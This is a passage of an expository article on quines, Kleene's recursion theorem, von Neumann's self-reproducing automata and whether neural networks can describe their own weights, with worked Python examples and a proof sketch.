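# Neural network quines, the recursion theorem and complete self-description

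## What is a complete self-description, and why might it seem impossible?

A complete self-description is a full specification of a system that the system itself produces. The simplest example is a quine, a program that takes no input and prints exactly its own source code. Programmers write quines as puzzles, but the theory behind them comes from the recursion theorem, which the American logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. It implies that any computation can have access to its own full code. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) recounts how John von Neumann reached the same problem in the late 1940s by asking how a machine could build another machine as complex as itself. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks, the kind of system behind today's language models, to output the numbers that define them.

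A program that prints all of its own code may still be unable to predict what it will do next, verify its own conclusions, or track what is happening in its memory.

### Programs and interpreters

A program is a list of instructions for a computer, and its source code is the text of those instructions. The text does nothing until an interpreter reads it and carries it out. For a program written in the language Python, the interpreter is a second program, also called Python.

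An interpreter can run any program in its language, and in many languages a programmer can write the interpreter in the language itself. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) treats this ability as a kind of gold standard for a model of computation. Such an interpreter takes a finite description of any program and an input, and runs the program on that input. A program is therefore also data, which another program can store, copy, print or change. In principle, a program can also do these things with its own text.

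A description of a program counts as complete if the usual interpreter could run the program from that description alone, so it need not describe the interpreter itself. A quine in Python, for example, prints its own source code but not the source code of Python or the wiring of the processor. Zhang and colleagues point out that ordinary copying also depends on something outside the original, such as a scanner for a sheet of paper or an operating system with a copy command for a computer file.

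### Networks, weights and activations

A neural network is a program that consists mostly of numbers. Its smallest unit, the neuron, multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and adds another number, the bias. In a common design, it then replaces any negative result with zero. *microgpt* (2026), a university lab on AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's 200-line language model, includes a neuron with one input, a weight of 2 and a bias of −3. An input of 1 gives 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, so the neuron outputs 0. An input of 4 gives an output of 5. The weight and bias are the same in both cases.

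A network's weights (a term that usually includes the biases) are the numbers learned in training, and they determine what the network computes. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input.

Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A forward pass is a single run through all the layers, from input to output. During a forward pass, according to *microgpt*, "only the activations move". The weights change during training, when, as Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* explains, the system compares its predictions with the right answers and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

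A language model is a network that works on tokens, which are numbered pieces of text. Karpathy's model learned from about 32,000 first names and has only 27 tokens, one for each letter and one that marks where a name begins and ends. Commercial models use longer chunks of text. Each forward pass predicts the next token. The software around the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs another pass, so an answer of 500 tokens takes roughly 500 passes, all with the same weights. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once.

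Karpathy's model has 4,192 weights, which a person could print on a few sheets of paper. Willison (2026) reported in *Qwen3.6-27B* that the model of that name, which Alibaba released in April 2026, has about 27 billion weights in a 55.6-gigabyte file. He tried a compressed version of 16.8 gigabytes, running it with a separate program, llama-server, which he set to a context window of 65,536 tokens. The weight file can't run without such a program, just as Python source code can't run without Python. The model has about 400,000 weights for every token in that window.

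A network's weights correspond to a program's source code, and the code that runs the network corresponds to the interpreter. The activations correspond to what a running program holds in memory.

### A map of England on English ground

The classic argument against complete self-description comes from the American philosopher Josiah Royce. He gave it in *The One, the Many, and the Infinite*, a supplementary essay to his Gifford Lectures of 1899 and 1900, which the Gifford Archives now host. Many people have met it second-hand. Peters (2008) notes in *Resemblance Made Absolutely Exact* that readers of the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges know Royce mainly for the image in this argument.

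Suppose someone draws a perfect map of England on a patch of English ground. A perfect map shows every marking on the surface of the country, natural or artificial. The map is now one of those markings, so it must include a smaller map of itself, which must include a still smaller one, and so on without end. If any map in the series lacked a smaller copy, the original map would not be perfect.

A real map could contain only a few nested maps of itself. At one ten-thousandth of full size, a map of a country 600 kilometres long is 60 metres long. The map on that map is 6 millimetres long, and the next is less than a thousandth of a millimetre. The one after that would have to be smaller than an atom.

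Royce admitted that nobody could build such a thing. He offered it in pursuit of a positive account of infinity, rather than as a refutation, and he found that account in the work of the German mathematician Richard Dedekind. Dedekind defined a collection as infinite if its members can be paired one to one with the members of only part of it. The whole numbers qualify because every number *n* can be paired with 2*n*, and the even numbers are only part of the whole numbers. A finite collection never qualifies. Royce thought that the self, in its complete expression, was an infinite system in this sense.

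A program's source code is finite, so it cannot contain a complete copy of itself as one part among others. If the code is *n* characters long, the copy would also have to be *n* characters long, but it would have to be shorter than *n* because it is only part of the code.

Anyone who tries to write a quine without knowing the trick runs into the same problem in practice, as Realpe-Gómez (2020) describes in *Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics*. The program `print('print("Hello world!")')` prints the program `print("Hello world!")`, but it does not print itself, because it has one more print command than its output. With a third print command, the output is still one command short. Realpe-Gómez compares this to the homunculus fallacy, the attempt to explain how a person sees by placing a little observer inside the head, who would then need an observer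 of his own.

The order of construction also seems to be a problem, regardless of size. To build a machine that outputs its own description, the builder apparently needs that description, and therefore the machine itself, before starting. *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* gives this as the reason a self-reproducing machine might seem impossible, then derives one in a few lines from the recursion theorem.

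### Containing a text and generating it

The counting argument above correctly shows that no source code can contain a verbatim copy of itself as a proper part. Concluding that no program can output its own source code requires the further premise that a program must already contain a verbatim copy of whatever it outputs.

That premise is false. The Python line `print("ab" * 1000)` has 18 characters and prints 2,000. The program contains a short rule for producing the long text rather than the text itself. The same is true of the map, and Royce came close to saying so when he remarked that all the maps within maps express a single plan. The one-line instruction "draw the whole of England here, at one ten-thousandth of its size" determines every detail of the endless series of maps.

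A short program can produce a long output, but producing its own text exactly is harder. A quine does this by using one stored piece of text twice, once as a template and once as the filling for it. A neural network can output its own weights, even though it has far more weights than outputs, because it can return them one at a time. Zhang and colleagues also allow that a language model's description of itself need not be a literal, uncompressed copy of every weight.

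What remains of the regress argument depends on whether the thing being described stays the same. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe that a map can describe a territory that includes the map, as long as the world "holds still". Their counterexample is a road under construction. Someone wants to map its final route, but the construction crew will see the map and build the road differently to prove it wrong, so no map of the road can be right. Source code holds still in this sense, because printing a program does not alter its text, though printing may well change what the program does and what it has in memory.

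### One thermostat, four tasks

Take a thermostat program that reads the room temperature once a minute and then applies two rules:

```
if temperature < 19: heater = "on"
if temperature > 21: heater = "off"
```

Between 19 and 21 degrees neither rule applies, so the heater stays as it was. The code never changes. The memory stores the latest temperature and whether the heater is on, both of which can change.

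*Self-description* means producing a full specification of one's own fixed program or weights. A programmer could extend the thermostat so that pressing a button makes it print its entire source code without opening any file, as a quine does. The printout would include the lines that do the printing.

*Self-inspection* means reading one's own code or weights from a place that stores them. This is much easier to program, because the thermostat just opens the file that holds its code and prints it. The printout would be identical to that of a thermostat that generates its code from within. To tell the two apart, someone would have to change the file while the programs are running. The thermostat that reads the file would then print the new contents, while the other would still print its own code.

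For a language model, self-inspection would mean receiving its own weight file as input. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, describes work by Rikiya Takehi and colleagues in which leading models, particularly OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, received a model's raw weights as text, then interpreted and modified them. However, Zhang and colleagues found no established evidence that language models in public use have access to their own weights, which would in any case be many times too large for the context window.

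*Self-prediction* means stating what one will do before doing it. Suppose that at two o'clock the thermostat's display shows "heater on at 2:10". The source code doesn't contain that statement, so the program has to work it out by applying its own rules to the next ten minutes. It also needs the temperatures for those minutes, which no description of the code supplies. As with the road map, displaying the prediction can make it false. Someone may read it, decide that the room is about to get stuffy and turn up a radiator in the next room, so that the temperature never drops below 19 and the heater stays off.

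*Self-monitoring* means recording one's own changing internal state while running. Here the thermostat writes the temperature and the heater's status to a log every minute. The source code cannot replace this log, because two thermostats with identical code can be in different states. If both are in rooms at exactly 20 degrees, one may have its heater on because its room is warming up from 18, while the other has its heater off because its room is cooling down from 22. A log of everything in memory, however, would have to include the memory that holds the log, and every new entry would add to what the next one must record. Royce's regress is therefore harder to avoid here than it was for the source code.

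In a neural network, the weights correspond to a program's code and the activations to its memory. The weights stay fixed while the model answers a question, but the activations are new with every token. A network that output all of its weights without error would have given a complete self-description, but a reader would still not know what the network was computing at that moment. A model that writes "I am not sure about this answer" makes a claim about its present state, and even if the claim is true, a reader could not infer any weight's value from it. "The model knows itself" could refer to either achievement, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The division is less clean for a system that keeps training while in use, because its weights change too, and any description of them soon goes out of date.

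## How can a program print its own source code?

Nested print commands always fall short of printing the whole program, because the nine characters of the outermost `print('` and `')` never appear in the output. Storing the text under a name gets closer. This program stores a copy of its second line and prints it:

```
s = 'print(s)'
print(s)
```

The output is `print(s)`, so only the first line is missing. That line is `s = ` followed by the stored text in quotation marks, so the program could print it by using the stored text a second time, with the quotation marks added.

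The same recipe works in English. Suppose someone receives this instruction:

> Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows it writes out exactly the instruction they received.

### A two-line quine, character by character

Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, give a version in two lines of Python:

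```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s%%s)'
print(s%s)
```

The first line stores a text under the name `s`. Inside quotation marks, Python reads `\n` as a single line break, so the stored text has 18 characters and looks like this:

```
s = %r
print(s%%s)
```

The second line of the program fills in this text and prints the result. In the expression `s%s`, the `%` sign tells Python to treat the text on its left as a template and to fill the gaps in it with the value on its right. Here both are the same text. Python works through the template from left to right:

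1. It copies `s = ` unchanged.
2. It reaches `%r`, which marks a gap. Python fills the gap with the stored text as a programmer would have to type it, with quotation marks around it and `\n` in place of the line break. This adds the 21 characters `'s = %r\nprint(s%%s)'`.
3. It copies the line break and then `print(s`.
4. It turns `%%` into a single `%`. The template needs two because Python would take a single one for the start of a gap.
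5. It copies `s)`.

The result has 25 characters on the first line and 10 on the second, and it matches the program exactly. (The `print` command also adds a line break at the end, as most text files have.)

The text that Python substitutes for `%r` contains another `%r`, which has to be there because the original first line contains it too. The process stops because Python does not substitute anything for this second `%r`.

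Most quines have this structure: a description, here the stored text, and a body that uses it twice.

Chang and Lipson credit Douglas Hofstadter with coining the name "quine" in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He chose it in honour of the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, who studied sentences that refer to themselves indirectly. The best known is: "Yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation" yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation. It refers to itself without using the words "this sentence", by giving directions for building a sentence that turns out to be identical to it.

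### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Von Neumann had found the same arrangement for machines three decades earlier. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave in September 1948, he noted that living things reproduce without getting simpler. This conflicts with a common intuition that a machine should be more complicated than any machine it builds, because it needs a complete description of that machine as well as equipment for carrying out the description. By that reasoning, each generation of machines should be simpler than the last.

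He imagined a machine floating in a reservoir among an unlimited supply of elementary parts, such as girders, switches and muscles. *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann and Burks, 1966), which the philosopher Arthur Burks edited and completed after von Neumann's death, gives the design in more detail. It has three units and a tape, which is a chain of parts that carries coded instructions:

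- The constructor, A, reads a tape that describes a machine and builds that machine.
- The copier, B, duplicates any tape, whatever is on it.
- The controller, C, switches A and B on in turn and handles the finished products.

To make the machine reproduce, its designer gives it a tape that describes A, B and C together. B turns the tape into two copies. A follows one copy, using it up, and builds a new A, B and C. C then attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it. The new machine can do the same. The old one no longer has a tape, but Burks points out that it could keep one if B made three copies.

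The tape describes the three units but not itself. If it also had to describe itself, it would run into Royce's regress. In a later version of the design, the machine is a pattern on a grid of square cells. By von Neumann's figures, a rectangle of *n* cells needs a description at least 2*n* + 12 cells long, so a machine that fills 100 by 100 cells needs a tape of at least 20,012 cells. The tape cannot fit inside the machine, so it is attached to the outside. A copier of fixed size can duplicate a tape of any length, because it doesn't need a description of the tape.

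The design also solves the puzzle about the order of construction. Von Neumann defined A, B and C without mentioning any particular machine they would build. An engineer could therefore finish all three, write their description on a tape and attach it last. Attaching the tape does not change the units it describes, so the description stays correct.

The copier could in principle duplicate the machine directly, without a tape. Von Neumann rejected this because the copier would have to probe each part to identify it, and a working machine may change in response, while a tape stays as it is. He also thought it very likely that a device able to copy any machine without a description would run into logical paradoxes. *Fifty Years of Research on Self-Replication* (Sipper, 1998) describes a design by Ibáñez and colleagues that replicates by inspecting itself, building up the description as it goes.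 However, their machines are small loops of cells, so they do not settle whether one copier could copy every machine.

### How far the comparison goes

Zhang and colleagues matched von Neumann's units to the parts of a one-line Python quine, and the same matching works for the two-line version. Von Neumann himself likened the tape to a gene and the work of B to the duplication of genetic material, five years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA.

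| Von Neumann's machine | Task | Python quine | Living cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tape | Describe the machine | The text stored as `s` | DNA |
| Constructor A | Build from the description | `s%s`, which fills in the template | Ribosomes and other machinery that make proteins |
| Copier B | Duplicate the description | `%r`, which inserts the text | Enzymes that duplicate DNA |
| Controller C | Coordinate A and B | `print` | Signals that control growth and division |

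The Python column matches von Neumann's design only loosely. His A and B are separate devices, while in the quine a single operation both fills in the template and copies the text. The `%r` is part of the stored text, so it belongs to the tape as well as the copier. It also resembles the part of each of von Neumann's descriptions that specifies where in the machine the tape goes. `print` doesn't coordinate anything, because Python itself determines the order of events. The largest difference is that a quine produces only text, whereas von Neumann's machine produces a working machine.

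The comparison does hold for mutations. Von Neumann observed that a change to the tape passes to later generations. Suppose a programmer adds an extra line to the stored text of the quine, but not to its body:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s%%s)\ntotal = 2 + 2'
print(s%s)
```

This program is not a quine, because its output has a third line, `total = 2 + 2`. But the three-line output is a quine, and each time it runs, it does the sum and prints all three lines. If the programmer instead adds the sum to the body and leaves the stored text alone, the program prints the original two lines without the sum. If `print` loses its last letter in the stored text, the program still runs, but it prints a program that stops with an error. Similarly, if a change to the tape of von Neumann's machine damages the description of A, B or C, the offspring is usually sterile.

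Sipper compares the two uses of the tape to translation and transcription in cells. In translation, ribosomes build proteins from genetic instructions, which matches A's work well. Transcription is a less exact match for B, because it produces a working copy of a gene in a related molecule, RNA, whereas a daughter cell gets its own DNA through replication.

Von Neumann's tape describes every part of his machine, but he thought that a gene probably contains only "general pointers, general cues". A gene can work with so little information because it acts inside a living organism, which already has much of what is needed. A cell also reproduces by growing and dividing rather than by assembling its offspring from loose parts, and each daughter cell receives working ribosomes and part of the membrane along with the DNA.

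### What the interpreter contributes

A Python quine depends on the Python interpreter as DNA depends on the cell. The two printed lines don't define `%r`, which adds quotation marks, and an interpreter for another language would probably report an error. Chang and Lipson mention a chain of programs in 128 programming languages by Endoh (2017), in which each program prints the next and the last prints the first. Every text in that chain is a full description, but each needs a different interpreter.

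A program could also print its interpreter's source code, but the interpreter needs something to run it too, and all software ultimately runs on a processor, which printed code cannot supply. Von Neumann's machine likewise depends on its reservoir of parts and on the laws that govern them. He admitted that by taking the parts for granted he had left out half of the problem, and perhaps the more important half.

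The more an interpreter does, the shorter the description can be. The quine above relies on `%r` to add the quotation marks and write the line break as `\n`. Without `%r`, the program has to supply these characters itself, using their code numbers, which are 39 for the quotation mark and 10 for the line break:

```
s = 's = %c%s%c%cprint(s%%(39,s,39,10))'
print(s%(39,s,39,10))
```

This is also a quine, but it has 62 characters instead of 36.

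Machines on a grid show a similar trade-off. Their interpreter is the rule that determines how each cell changes, and a rule with more possible states per cell can do more, so the machine can use fewer cells. Von Neumann used 29 states, and according to Sipper, estimates of the size of his machine range from 50,000 to 200,000 cells. In the late 1960s, Codd used only 8 states, but his machine took up about 100 million cells. In 1995, Pesavento added three states to von Neumann's 29, and his machine was substantially smaller than the original. The trade-off isn't strict, since Devore later simplified Codd's system and reduced the machine to about 100,000 cells.

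In the most extreme cases, a program outputs its own source only because of how the interpreter handles it. Some programmable calculators display the value of a program's last line, so the one-character program `1` outputs `1`. In many languages, even an empty file is a valid program, and it prints nothing, which is its source code. Chang and Lipson call this a trivial quine. In 1994, an empty file won a prize for "worst abuse of the rules" at a contest for obscure C programs.

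Von Neumann had warned against the same move. He argued that if the elementary parts are as capable as whole organisms, one has "defined the whole problem away". In his lecture, he pointed out that the list of parts could shrink to a single item if that item did enough. He recommended about a dozen simple parts as a common-sense compromise but gave no formal rule for choosing them.

Von Neumann did suggest a way to exclude trivial cases like a growing crystal, which makes more of itself but which hardly anyone would call self-reproducing. He proposed that a self-reproducing system must also be able to pass on mutations. The two-line quine meets this condition, as the added sum showed, but the empty program does not, because it has no description to change. However, the calculator program also meets it. If someone changes the `1` to a `2`, the output is `2`, although the calculator still does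 all the copying.

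## What does Kleene's recursion theorem prove?

Kleene's recursion theorem proves that if a programmer can write a program that takes two inputs, a source code and some other data, then there is also a program that takes only the data and does the same work on its own source code. A quine builds its own source code and prints it, but the theorem also covers programs that count the characters in their code, search it for a particular word or run it. As an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the theorem points out, this holds even if neither the programming language nor the operating system has a built-in way to fetch the code.

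The theorem first appeared in a paper on notations for ordinal numbers, which continue the sequence of whole numbers past infinity. Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, notes that Kleene stated and proved it in the last two lines of a section. When students asked how he had found the proof, he said he just "fiddled around". According to Terwijn (2024), in *Fixed Point Theorems in Computability Theory*, Kleene had found a similar theorem in the lambda calculus, a notation in which a function can take any function as input, including itself, and then translated it into the theory of computable functions.

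### Programs as numbers

A function is computable if some program computes it. Many programs finish on some inputs and run forever on others. For example, a program that tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds a number whose square equals the input will output 3 for 9 but never stop for 10. Logicians call the functions that programs compute *partial* computable functions, because they may have no output for some inputs. A function that has an output for every input is *total*.

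Every program's source code is a finite text, so we can list all the programs in a language and give each one a number, called its index. *Formalizing computability theory via partial recursive functions* (Carneiro, 2018) uses a small language in which program 0 always outputs 0 and program 1 adds one to its input. A longer program's index follows from the indexes of its parts, and every whole number is the index of exactly one program. A computer can convert source code to an index and back, so a program that has one can compute the other.

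Here, run(*e*, *y*) stands for the output of program number *e* on input *y*, which logicians usually write as φₑ(*y*). In Carneiro's list, run(1, 5) = 6. An equation between two such expressions means that both sides have the same value or that neither has one.

An index identifies a program's text, and many different texts can compute the same function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* shows how to produce endless variants of any program by inserting instructions that add some number and then subtract it. The variants have different indices but give the same outputs.

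### Filling in an input

The proof needs one tool, the s-m-n theorem. Take a program with two inputs, *x* and *y*, that outputs their sum. If a programmer fixes *x* at 3, the result is a program with one input that outputs 3 + *y*. The s-m-n theorem shows that a computer can do this rewriting automatically, for any program and any value. More precisely, there is a total computable function, here called fill, such that for every program *p*, value *v* and input *y*:

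```
run(fill(p, v), y) = run(p, v, y)
```

The name comes from Kleene's notation, where *m* inputs are filled in and *n* remain open. The function fill always finishes, even if *p* would run forever, because it only writes a new program and never runs *p*.

In a practical language, filling in an input can be as simple as adding a line such as `x = 3` at the top of the program. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (Jones, 2013) describes how programmers have turned this operation into a technique called partial evaluation. If the program is an interpreter and the input is the source code of another program, filling it in gives a compiled version of that program.

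### The theorem and its proof

Kleene's theorem, in the form most useful here, is that for every partial computable function *g*(*x*, *y*) there is an index *e* such that, for every *y*, run(*e*, *y*) = *g*(*e*, *y*).

The function *g* describes the task, *x* is the place for a program's index, and *y* is the ordinary input. The proof constructs *e*:

1. Define a new function *h*(*x*, *y*) = *g*(fill(*x*, *x*), *y*). To compute it, take program *x*, fill in its first input with its own index, and hand the index of the resulting program to *g* along with *y*.
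2. Both fill and *g* are computable, so *h* is computable too, and some program computes it. Let *d* be the index of such a program. Then run(*d*, *x*, *y*) = *g*(fill(*x*, *x*), *y*) for all *x* and *y*.
3. Fill in the first input of program *d* with *d* itself, and let *e* = fill(*d*, *d*).
4. Run program *e* on any input *y*:

```
run(e, y) = run(fill(d, d), y)    because e = fill(d, d)
          = run(d, d, y)          by the s-m-n theorem
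          = g(fill(d, d), y)      by the choice of d
          = g(e, y)               because e = fill(d, d)
```

This completes the proof. It isn't circular, because program *d* is finished before *e* exists and doesn't refer to *e*. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine avoids circularity in the same way. In the proof, *d* serves as both the machine and the tape, because *e* consists of the instructions of *d* together with a stored copy of *d*.

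For the proof to work, a programming language only needs to be able to fill in inputs and chain computations. It doesn't need an interpreter for its own programs. Jones shows that a tiny language without loops or tests is enough for the construction. Moss, in *Recursion Theorems and Self-Replication Via Text Register Machine Programs*, gives explicit programs for a simple machine that stores words in its registers, without using an interpreter or coding programs as numbers.

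Carneiro has also proved the theorem in Lean, a language in which a program checks every logical step. Most of the 3,340 lines in his four files set up the theory of computable functions, after which the theorem takes only a few steps. The work is now part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Its documentation page *Gödel Numbering for Partial Recursive Functions* lists the s-m-n theorem as `smn` and Kleene's theorem as `fixed_point₂`.

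### A quine and a program that measures itself

To get a quine, let *g*(*x*, *y*) = *x*. The theorem then gives a program *e* that outputs its own index, *e*, on every input.

Other choices of *g* give other programs that use their own code. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *g*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y* gives a program that adds its own index to any number it receives. Jones describes a program that outputs 1 if the input is its own text and 0 otherwise. A later section uses the theorem to build a program that does the opposite of whatever someone predicts.

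A Python program that reports the length of its own source code illustrates the construction. A program's text can take the place of its index. To fill in `x`, we add a first line that assigns it the value. For a program text `p` and a value `v`, the expression `'x = %r\n' % v + p` does this. As in the earlier quine, `%r` inserts the value with quotation marks around it.

The task *g* is to print the length of `x`, which in Python is `print(len(x))`. Program *d* has to replace `x` with the filled-in version of `x` and then carry out the task:

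```
x = 'x = %r\n' % x + x
print(len(x))
```

This text has 36 characters. It doesn't run yet, because nothing has given `x` a value. Filling in `x` with the text of *d* itself produces the finished program *e*:

```
x = "x = 'x = %r\\n' % x + x\nprint(len(x))"
x = 'x = %r\n' % x + x
print(len(x))
```

The first line of this program stores the text of *d* under the name `x`. Python puts double quotation marks around the text because it contains single ones, and writes `\\n` for a backslash followed by the letter n. The second line assembles the complete source code from four pieces: the 4 characters `x = `, the 40 characters of the quoted text, one line break, and the 36 characters of *d*. The third line prints the program's length, 81.

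If the task is `print(x)` instead, the same construction gives a 71-character quine. If the task is `print(len(x) + int(input()))`, it gives a 111-character program that adds its own length to a number the user types, so typing 5 prints 116.

The much shorter program `print(8)` also prints its own length, which is eight characters. Someone can find it by trial and error, but it never builds or measures its source code, so its output becomes wrong if a programmer adds a comment. With the theorem's construction, the programmer can include the comment in the task and rebuild the program, which then counts the comment too.

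### Same behaviour, different text

Many textbooks give the theorem in a different form, which comes from the logician Hartley Rogers. For every total computable function *f* there is an index *e* such that run(*e*, *y*) = run(*f*(*e*), *y*) for every *y*.

Here *f* works like an automatic editor that returns an edited version of any program. By Rogers's theorem, every such editor leaves the behaviour of at least one program unchanged. To derive this from Kleene's form, let *g*(*x*, *y*) = run(*f*(*x*), *y*), so that *g* edits program *x* and runs the result on *y*. This function is computable because an interpreter can run any program from its index. Kleene's theorem then gives a program *e* for which run(*e*, *y*) = *g*(*e*, *y*) = run(*f*(*e*), *y*).

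Carneiro instead proves Rogers's form first, then applies it to an editor that inserts each program's index into a program for *g*, which gives Kleene's form.

In Rogers's theorem, a fixed point of a function *f* is an index *e* such that programs *e* and *f*(*e*) compute the same function. The indices themselves can differ, whereas an ordinary fixed point requires *f*(*e*) = *e*. For example, *f*(*x*) = *x* + 1 changes every number, so it has no ordinary fixed point, but the theorem implies that somewhere in the list two neighbouring programs, *e* and *e* + 1, compute the same function. Similarly, an editor that adds a comment at the top of every program changes every text but no program's behaviour.

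A harder case is an editor that rewrites each program so that it adds 1 to its final output. A fixed point of this editor must run forever on every input, because any output it gave would be changed. In a language where every program finishes, the editor has no fixed point, so Rogers's form fails. Kleene's form can still hold in such a language, since its proof uses no interpreter, but *g* must then be a function that the language can compute.

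The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the logician Robert Soare's remark that the proof is best pictured as "a diagonal argument that fails". The picture is a table with a row and a column for every whole number. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the program whose index program *i* outputs on input *j*, or a program that never finishes if there is no output. The diagonal consists of the entries whose row and column numbers are equal. A computer can produce, for each column, a program that behaves like the diagonal entry there, so some row, *d*, matches the diagonal's behaviour in every column.

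Applying *f* to every program in row *d* gives an edited row. A computer can produce this row too, so it is in the table, as row *k*. The program in column *k* of row *k* is the edited version of the program in column *k* of row *d*. It is also on the diagonal, so it behaves like the unedited program. That program therefore behaves the same before and after editing. A successful diagonal argument would show that the edited row is missing from the table, but this row is in the table, so *f* must leave the behaviour of at least one program unchanged.

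Many logicians call Kleene's form the second recursion theorem, because his 1952 textbook also contains a different result known as the first recursion theorem. But Terwijn uses "second" for a version with an extra parameter.

### One procedure for every task

The proof does more than show that a suitable program exists. Its steps are the same for every *g*, so a computer can carry them out. In Python, the whole procedure takes three lines:

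```
def build(task):
    d = "x = 'x = %r\\n' % x + x\n" + task
    return 'x = %r\n' % d + d
```

Given the text `print(len(x))`, `build` returns the 81-character program above, and given `print(x)`, it returns the quine. Logicians call this property uniformity. The procedure works without determining what the task does or whether it ever finishes. Moschovakis reports that his colleague Leo Harrington invokes the theorem when he needs a program's own index in the middle of a complicated definition.

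Not every fixed-point theorem is uniform. Terwijn describes Arslanov's extension of the recursion theorem to certain functions *f* that no ordinary program can compute. These functions also have fixed points, but the proof gives only an infinite list of candidates, at least one of which is a fixed point. Terwijn had shown earlier that no single computable procedure can find a fixed point for every such function.

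### A program that simulates itself

A program that has its own source code can also run it. Zhang and colleagues base their account of self-improving AI on such a program. They credit it to Cutland's 1980 textbook, where it is called "introspection".

Let *g*(*x*, *y*) be the result of running program *x* on input *y* for at most *T* steps, where *T* is a fixed limit such as a million. The result is the program's output if it finishes in time and the message "unfinished" otherwise, so *g* is computable and always has a value. Kleene's theorem then gives a program *e* that, on input *y*, runs its own code on *y* for at most *T* steps and reports the result.

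The program that the proof constructs always outputs "unfinished", however large *T* is. Suppose the simulated run finished after *t* steps. The real run has the same code and input, so it must also take *t* steps. But the real run has to build the source code and then simulate all *t* steps, each of which takes at least one real step, so it takes more than *t* steps, which is a contradiction. A variant that output the contents of the simulated memory at step *T* would still correctly describe the beginning of its own run.

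Carneiro's formalisation includes an evaluator that could do the simulating. It limits repetitions and the size of the numbers instead of counting steps. He proved that the evaluator always finishes, that any answer it gives is correct, and that, for any program that has an answer, it finds that answer if the limit is high enough.

Kleene's form of the theorem also covers partial functions, so it applies even without the limit, although Zhang and colleagues argue that the limit is necessary because the theorem requires the simulation to be a total function. Without the limit, *g*(*x*, *y*) is run(*x*, *y*), and the theorem gives a program *e* for which run(*e*, *y*) = run(*e*, *y*). Jones points out that this equation places no restriction on *e*, because it is true of every program. The program that the construction produces in this case never outputs anything, because it builds its own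 code and starts to run it, the simulated copy does the same, and so on without end. The limit guarantees that the program eventually gives an answer.

Some programs can run their own code without any limit, as long as each run has less to compute than the one before. Jones uses the factorial function, which multiplies all the whole numbers from 1 up to the input. Let *g*(*x*, *y*) be 1 if *y* is 0, and otherwise *y* times run(*x*, *y* − 1). The resulting program computes the factorial of 3 by running its own code on 2, then on 1, then on 0, where it stops. Functions that call themselves in this way are called recursive, and the theorem is so named because it allows them even in a language with no command for recursion.

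### Programs that lack their own code

Given a task, the theorem produces a new program for it. It doesn't show that an existing program has a description of itself. For example, the thermostat program from the first section can't print its source code unless someone adds instructions for doing so.

For any program *p*, however, there is an equivalent program that builds its own code. Let *g*(*x*, *y*) = run(*p*, *y*), so that *g* ignores *x*. The resulting program *e* constructs its complete source code, ignores it, and then does exactly what *p* does. An observer who sees only inputs and outputs can't tell *p* and *e* apart, except perhaps by how long they take. Outputs alone therefore can't show that a program lacks a self-description or, as `print(8)` illustrates, that it has one.

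The same caution applies to language models. Zhang and colleagues state that the construction does not by itself show that current models implement such a mechanism. Someone has to examine or test a particular model to find out whether it can produce its own weights.

### The cost of using one's own code

Logicians in the 1930s wanted to know what programs can compute at all, so the theorem doesn't limit the resulting program's length or running time. The Python version needs little extra code or time. If the task is a single line of *t* characters with no quotation marks or backslashes, the finished program has 2*t* + 55 characters, because it contains the task once as an instruction and once inside the stored text. Building the source code takes one line.

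The same step takes longer in other languages. Jones tested Moss's version of the construction on a machine that has to read its data one symbol at a time. Even for a small task, the program took between 20,000 and 40,000 steps to build its own code before reading its input. Kleene's original construction took about twice as long. In Jones's tiny language without loops, the number of steps doesn't depend on the length of the task, because the program can refer to a stored text without copying it.

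Running the code can take far more computation than building it. In 1989, Jones and three colleagues used Kleene's construction to build a factorial program and found that its running time grew exponentially with the input. The program contains an interpreter that runs a copy of the program, and the interpreter in that copy runs another, and so on, with one more level for each number it multiplies. If each level made the code ten times slower, the innermost level for the factorial of 5 would run 100,000 times slower than normal.

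They avoided this by adding two features to the language. The first is a symbol, `*`, whose value is the text of the running program. The interpreter already has that text, so the program no longer needs to generate it. The second is a command that runs a text directly on the existing interpreter, without starting another one inside it. The factorial program then took time proportional to its input. In the terms used here, they replaced self-description with self-inspection. However, every program in the language now had to run through an interpreter, even if it never used its own code.

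## When can a neural network contain its own weights?

The recursion theorem produces programs, but it extends to a kind of neural network if a computer can translate any program into an equivalent network of that kind. Whether this is possible depends on how long the network may run and how much it can store while running.

### Recurrent networks

In a recurrent network, the neurons' outputs at one step become inputs at the next, so the network can run for as long as a task requires. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, proved that such networks can simulate every Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. Each neuron works like the one in the first section, but caps its output at 1. By their count, 1,058 neurons are enough for a universal machine, which can run any program it receives as input.

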